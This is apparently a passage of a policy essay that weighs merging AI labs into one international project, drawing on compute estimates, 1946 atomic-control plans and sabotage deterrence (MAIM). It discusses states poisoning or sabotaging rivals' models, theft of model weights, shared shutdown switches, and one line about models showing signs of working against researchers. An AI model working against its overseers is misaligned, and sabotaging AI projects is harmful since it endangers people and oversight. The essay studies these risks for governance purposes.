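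The best estimate of that growth is still fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. It comes from *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI. Epoch gives an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. However, it has little data on the largest closed models since early 2025, so the estimate may describe a trend that has already changed.

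If growth in training compute has slowed, the compute gained from a merger equals more months of growth. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute would fall to about 3.6 times a year.

| Yearly growth in training runs | Months of growth in a fourfold jump |
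|---|---|
| 6 times (top of Epoch's range) | 9 |
| 5 times (best estimate) | 10 |
| 4 times (bottom of the range) | 12 |
| 3.6 times (if runs stop getting longer) | 13 |
| 2.5 times (if runs grow only as fast as chip sales) | 18 |

Real developers have unequal amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Pooling everything would therefore give OpenAI the equivalent of about nine months of growth in computing power, and SpaceXAI 17 months. If only OpenAI and Anthropic merged, OpenAI would gain about four months of growth.

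### Why the jump might be smaller

A merger brings forward only the growth in computing power. AI also improves through better methods, and pooling chips would not make these arrive ten months sooner. The members' chips come from several makers and sit in different data centers, so they would not work as one machine on the first day. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and would have to bring their cloud contracts with them.

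Much of the computing power isn't available for training. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users, and Epoch found that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If a merged project kept the same proportions, its largest run would still be four times bigger. If it stopped serving the public and gave those chips to research, the run could be eight times bigger, worth more than 15 months. MAGIC, which would keep its strongest models inside the laboratory, would be closer to this case than MacAskill's project, which would sell access.

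The owner of a frontier lab may use much of its computing power for other things, as Google does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, far more than OpenAI used. But about half of it went to Google's cloud business, and some of the rest to older products such as recommendations. Google DeepMind probably got slightly less than half, which left it about level with OpenAI. Governments that owned a joint project would also have other uses for the chips.

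New money could add to the jump. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a national project that spends the same share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. After three years, the project could train a model with thousands of times the computing power used to train GPT-4, about two years ahead of schedule. Companies have since greatly increased their spending. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so an Apollo-sized budget would be about five times that, which is closer to one year of growth than two.

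### Reasons a merged project might be slower

Hadshar and Davidson, in their Forethought note, list more bureaucracy and less innovation among the factors that could offset the extra computing power. Commenters on the note disagreed about which would matter more. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the most important point missing from the note was that a single project would probably "massively slow down" progress. Another commenter guessed that it would speed progress up.

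Wentworth's example was nuclear fusion. He said researchers were learning quickly from many small projects in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that holds hot gas in place with magnets), persuaded governments to put the money into ever larger versions of it. He thinks better designs may have gone undiscovered as a result. Another reader replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and materials, and that research probably became centralized because fusion was hard. Nobody can test which explanation is right, but the worry applies to AI. The leaders of a project with the world's largest training run would be tempted to spend nearly everything on scaling up the current method.

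The same reader had asked whether government control slowed the American atomic program. Wentworth answered that it hadn't, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before then. That answer leaves out the British program, and combining it with the American one seems to have sped up the work. But the physicists had a fairly clear idea of what they needed to build. AI researchers still disagree about how to build AGI, so choosing a single approach early is riskier.

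A different commenter on the Forethought note pointed out that a laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and which experiments to drop, and that a badly run one with ten times the money might achieve less than a well-run one. With several companies, the best-run one sets the pace. If management were scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, the best of five companies would score 83 on average and a single project 50. Choosing managers from the best company would help the single project, though governments might choose them for other reasons.

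Security rules would slow a joint project too. One of MAGIC's isolated groups of scientists could spend weeks on an error that another group had already fixed. Researchers might also work less hard without a rival to beat. But a single project could charge high prices and pay lower salaries, because its customers and staff would have nowhere else to go. One reader thought the extra money could bring AGI sooner. Google did not have this hold over its staff, because other companies wanted to hire them.

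The extra computing power helps once, whereas bureaucracy would slow the work every month. If a merged project gained ten months at the start but then worked a quarter more slowly than the separate companies would have, it would lose three months a year and use up its head start in a little over three years.

One of the note's two authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress than speed it up, but said a large enough increase in computing power might change that view. A slow project would be an advantage for people who want more time before AGI, but the author was wary of this argument because bureaucracy would also make safety work slower and less competent.

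### Merging only the pretraining

A comment on the Forethought note describes in more detail the version of a single project that would only pretrain and test models. The project could do any further training its safety tests required, but it could not sell products or lobby politicians. More than five private companies would compete to sell adapted versions of its models, and only the project could increase the computing power used in pretraining.

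This would pool chips for the stage that benefits most clearly from size, while several companies would keep trying different ideas afterwards. Its supporters like it mainly because the public would still have a choice of suppliers. But the companies would need their own chips to adapt the models and serve customers, so the project would not get all the computing power in the earlier examples.

It would also leave part of the race in place. Companies forbidden to pretrain a larger model might put more effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining, where mistakes can also be dangerous. The project itself would build AI systems that do AI research, because it would have to test for that ability. Its managers would then hold the systems most useful for recursive self-improvement, even if they could not sell them.

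### When speed cancels the safety gain

A ten-month jump is good for safety only if the project uses enough of those months for caution. Suppose the separate companies would reach a dangerous capability threshold in 24 months, and their alignment researchers would finish one unit of work a month. If a merger brought the threshold ten months closer, the researchers would have to work about 1.7 times as fast to finish the same 24 units in the remaining 14 months.

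Pooling might speed up alignment work enough to avoid a pause if the companies had been keeping all their safety research secret, but not if they had already published most of it, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If a merger made alignment work only 1.4 times faster, researchers would finish about 20 units in 14 months, and the project would then have to pause for about three months while they finished the rest.

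That pause has to be longer if the companies are closer to the threshold when they merge. If they were 12 months away, the jump would leave only two months. Researchers working 1.4 times faster would finish about three units of work in that time, instead of the 12 they would have finished without the merger, and the project would have to pause for more than six months to make up the difference.

In both cases the pause is shorter than the ten months gained. So a project that spent the whole ten months on caution would reach the threshold on the same date as before, with more safety work done as long as pooling speeds up alignment at all. Its lead over non-members would be no smaller than before the merger, provided they didn't speed up in response. A project that spent the ten months on its next model would reach the threshold with less safety work done than if nobody had merged, unless pooling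 had made that work much faster.

A commenter on the note expected a single project to be better able to stop and investigate if researchers saw early signs that a model was working against them. But a project that can stop may not be willing to, as the Manhattan Project showed. Google had little reason to use any time it gained to be more cautious, because it had merged its laboratories to catch up with OpenAI, which was still racing.

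## International ownership of atomic plants, 1946: shared stakes and preventive attack

A merger that put the United States ten months further ahead would alarm the governments it left out, and one of them might attack the project before it succeeded. Supporters of a joint project hope to prevent this by giving rivals a share. American officials considered a similar offer in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Their experts expected that position to change greatly within five to twenty years.

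### Why inspectors were not enough

In January 1946 the secretary of state asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world could control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work, including Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the consultants' plan.

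The consultants first looked for a way to let each country run its own atomic industry while inspectors checked that nobody made bombs, but they concluded unanimously that this would fail. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also fall behind the technology, since they could not search for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. And any government that doubted its neighbors would have a reason to start a secret program.

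The consultants proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run the dangerous stages of atomic work. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, operate the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under license. For example, they could use radioactive materials in medicine or run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" (mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb). The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to be open to countries and companies.

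International ownership would make cheating easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whereas if every country may mine it, inspectors have to find out where the ore is going. The Authority's engineers would also be better at detecting cheating than a police force, because they would be working on the same technical problems as anyone trying to cheat. Similarly, researchers at a joint AI laboratory would probably understand a suspicious training run better than outside inspectors would.

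### A seized plant as an alarm

The Authority's plants would have to be built inside individual countries, and a host country could seize them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in a chapter reprinted by Atomic Archive, proposed spreading the plants among countries so that a seizure would bring little advantage, because other countries would still have similar plants on their own soil. The Authority would also keep its stockpiles small, so a country that seized them would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Other countries would know of the seizure at once and could use that time to prepare.

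Spreading internationally owned plants among countries would weaken the main reason for a race. In 1946 the large atomic plants were all in the United States, so other governments could either trust American intentions or start secret programs. A plant in their own territory would give them some protection if the United States turned hostile. Countries also would not have to compete for uranium, because the international Authority would control it.

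The plan also answered people who argued openly in those years for preventive war, on the grounds that a rival with a secret bomb could strike without warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the example of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued that Washington should use its atomic monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control, by threatening war if necessary.

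Suppose American intelligence officers saw a 30 percent chance that Moscow would have a bomb within a year. With no controls, the first proof might be an explosion over an American city, so some officials would want to attack because of that 30 percent chance. Under the Authority, the first proof would be an illegal mine or a seized reactor, perhaps a year before a bomb was ready, so waiting for evidence would be much safer. The plan did not rule out force, and the consultants thought an unauthorized reactor would call for preventive action, but governments would have been acting on a clear violation rather than a suspicion.

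According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), the Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan, a revised version of the international ownership proposal, at the United Nations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects plants but does not own them, came from a separate proposal, Atoms for Peace.

### The threat to sabotage AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think superintelligence creates a similar temptation to attack early. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, though the threat is to a rival's AI project rather than its country. A large national project would invite attack because it would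 be easy to see.

States would probably begin with methods less overt than missile strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and model poisoning (corrupting a rival's model) to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. It also distinguishes two motives for sabotage: fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage, and fear that it will build a misaligned system. A share in a joint project helps with the first fear but not much with the second, because a government that expects everyone to lose control of a system gains little from owning a tenth of it. A vote on safety or the power to stop the work would help that government more than a share of the profits.

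How much a share is worth depends on whether states would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States did not attack it, nor did it attack the Soviet program before the first Soviet test in 1949, even though Moscow could not yet have retaliated with atomic bombs. Countries have, however, attacked weaker or enemy programs. The Allies wrecked a Norwegian plant that supplied German atomic research, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

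This history is evidence that a great power may let a rival catch up without intervening. It is weaker evidence of what a great power would do if a rival were about to gain a permanent lead. After 1949 the United States still had more bombs than the Soviet Union, but a country that came second to superintelligence might have no way to respond.

Critics have mostly questioned whether sabotage could work as a stable deterrent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that each state would have to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence, which is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A data center that answers customers' questions may look much like one that is training a dangerous model. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

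MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, examines the assumptions behind such threats in *Refining MAIM*. It discusses Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. That idea works only if outsiders can detect a stage of progress at which stopping a project prevents superintelligence. If a country had already copied the important methods to a hidden site, destroying the visible one would achieve much less. In a newsletter post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts that threats of sabotage would produce the stability that the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

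Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because it leads each side to slow its own work as well as its rival's. But they warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable because a government would have to choose between bombing a data center and doing nothing.

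In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right measures could turn the urge to sabotage into stable deterrence. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for sabotage even if MAIM is a poor deterrent, since states might attack anyway, but it doesn't show that states would notice a dangerous project in time.

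### What a share has to guarantee

If the threat of preventive attack is real, a share makes a member reluctant to attack only as long as it believes it will receive that share. The 1946 plan tried to reassure members by putting plants in their territory, so that they would not have to rely on a promise. But balancing the plants among members would have taken years.

The Authority's first task would have been to take control of raw materials. The United States would have handed over its plants and knowledge in stages, on a schedule still to be negotiated, and could have kept making bombs in the meantime. In the chapter on the transition, also on the Atomic Archive site, the consultants reassured American readers that if the plan broke down partway, the United States would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet official could have read the same sentence as a reason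 to refuse, since Moscow would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists early and would have received an equal position later, if at all.

American officials had the opposite worry. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. A joint AI project would have the same timing problem. If partners contributed chips and money at the start but received their protections only once the system worked, they would be trusting the leader during the most dangerous period. They would be more secure if they had working shutdown switches and their parts of the divided key before the first large training run.

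The project must also prevent members from taking the models for themselves. The comparison with atomic plants is weakest here, because the consultants relied on a country needing a year to turn a seized plant into a useful stock of bombs, whereas a country that seized a trained model and the chips to run it could use it immediately. MacAskill proposes keeping the model encrypted except when several members agree to use it, which would serve the same purpose as a small, denatured stockpile. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, since the host country controls the building and could try to read the weights from the machines.

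Spreading the chips would still limit what a member could do with a stolen model. If nine members hosted equal shares of the chips and one stole the model, the other eight would have the same model and eight times the computing power. MacAskill's project would be less balanced because up to half of its data centers could be in the United States. If eight partners divided the other half equally, each would have about 6 percent, an eighth of what Washington could seize. Together they could match the United States, but only if they combined their chips and staff within days of a breach they had not expected.

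A single site has a further disadvantage, because one successful attack could stop the whole project. If an attacker had a 70 percent chance of disabling any one site, it would have a 70 percent chance of stopping work at the single laboratory that MAGIC proposes, but only about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of stopping all work if it had to disable four sites separately. But more sites also mean more places to steal from. If each site had a 5 percent chance of having its model weights stolen, four sites would have a 19 percent chance of at least one theft. The 1946 consultants could accept many sites because a seizure gave everyone time to respond, but the theft of an AI model might not.

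### A member that suspects exclusion

Suppose a member begins to think its partners will keep the finished system for themselves. A full share is worth 100 to the member and exclusion is worth 0. Attacking the project is worth 40, because an attack prevents the others from dominating the member but risks a war and ends its hope of a share. If q is the probability that the partners will honor its share, waiting is worth 100q on average, so the member should wait if q is above 0.4 and attack if q is lower.

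Legal ownership affects this calculation only through q. A government that sees only a 30 percent chance of keeping its share would do better to attack, even though it would be destroying its own property, because it no longer expects to keep that property.

A state outside the project starts from a worse position. Suppose the members have promised it medicines and cheap access worth 30. Even if it trusts them completely, it would get more from an attack, which is worth 40. If the promised benefits were worth 80, it would wait as long as it saw more than a 50 percent chance of receiving them. Generous benefits can therefore partly substitute for membership, and in the race model they would also lower an outsider's enmity. But non-members keep their motive for attacking if they get only a token payment or cannot enforce a larger one.

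The two states would also have different options.

| Option | Member that suspects exclusion | State outside |
|---|---|---|
| Check the suspicion | Can ask its own staff in the project | Relies on spies and satellites |
| Protest | Can vote or threaten to withdraw its chips | Can offer concessions in return for entry |
| Stop the work | Shutdown switch, if the treaty provides one | Cyberattack or missiles |
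| Take the model | Has people and perhaps machines inside | Has to break in |
| Build its own | Knows the methods, but breaks the treaty | Free to try, unless it has accepted limits |

So a member has less reason to attack than an outsider but much better opportunities, because it knows where the important machines are and when the next training run starts. But a member can also discover that its suspicion was wrong, while an outsider who misreads a satellite photograph may never find out. This ability to check may matter as much as the financial stake.

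Using a shutdown switch carries much less risk of war than firing a missile, so stopping the project might be worth 60 instead of 40. The member would then halt the work whenever q was below 0.6. It would be less likely to bomb its partners, but it would interrupt the project more often, sometimes because of a false rumor. For people who worry mainly about war, the switch is an improvement, because partners can restart a halted project if the switch has not destroyed the chips.

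The probability q would probably fall as the project approached success. At the start, the leading country needs its partners' money, chips and scientists. If AI systems later do most of the research, it will need the scientists much less, and its partners will notice. Their suspicion would then peak just before the project built its most important system, when they would also have their last chance to attack.

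### Shared control with a threat behind it

Some proposals would keep the threat of sabotage and try to make it less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowing inspections, so that states would not attack by mistake. They also suggest switches that rivals would hold jointly. They say little about joint ownership, though they briefly compare a "CERN for AI" to the Baruch Plan.

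Joint switches are already a kind of shared control. Other designs go further and would put most of the world's advanced chips in one international organization while letting a minority of members switch them off. With 20 members and a threshold of 30 percent, any six could stop the work, so a majority could not keep a reckless project running over their objections. But six governments could also stop a safe project to win a trade dispute, so the members would need a rule for restarting it.

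Under these designs, states outside the organization could still attack the chips directly, as the two sides could under Plan A. So could members who thought somebody had captured the organization. This would protect the world against a project that ignored its own switches, but it would keep some of the danger that joint ownership was supposed to remove. It would also make security harder to design. Strong physical and network security would stop thieves and terrorists, but it would also reassure the project's leaders that nobody could stop them. Rivals would fear the project less if they could easily disable it, but a small hostile state might then disable it too.

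Inspection by non-members could reduce this conflict. If Chinese inspectors could see that an allied project was still far from its next capability threshold, Beijing would have less reason to act on a rumor. But the project's members would have to admit inspectors from the country they most feared would copy their work, and they would probably agree only if the inspectors could confirm a training run's size and purpose without seeing the model.
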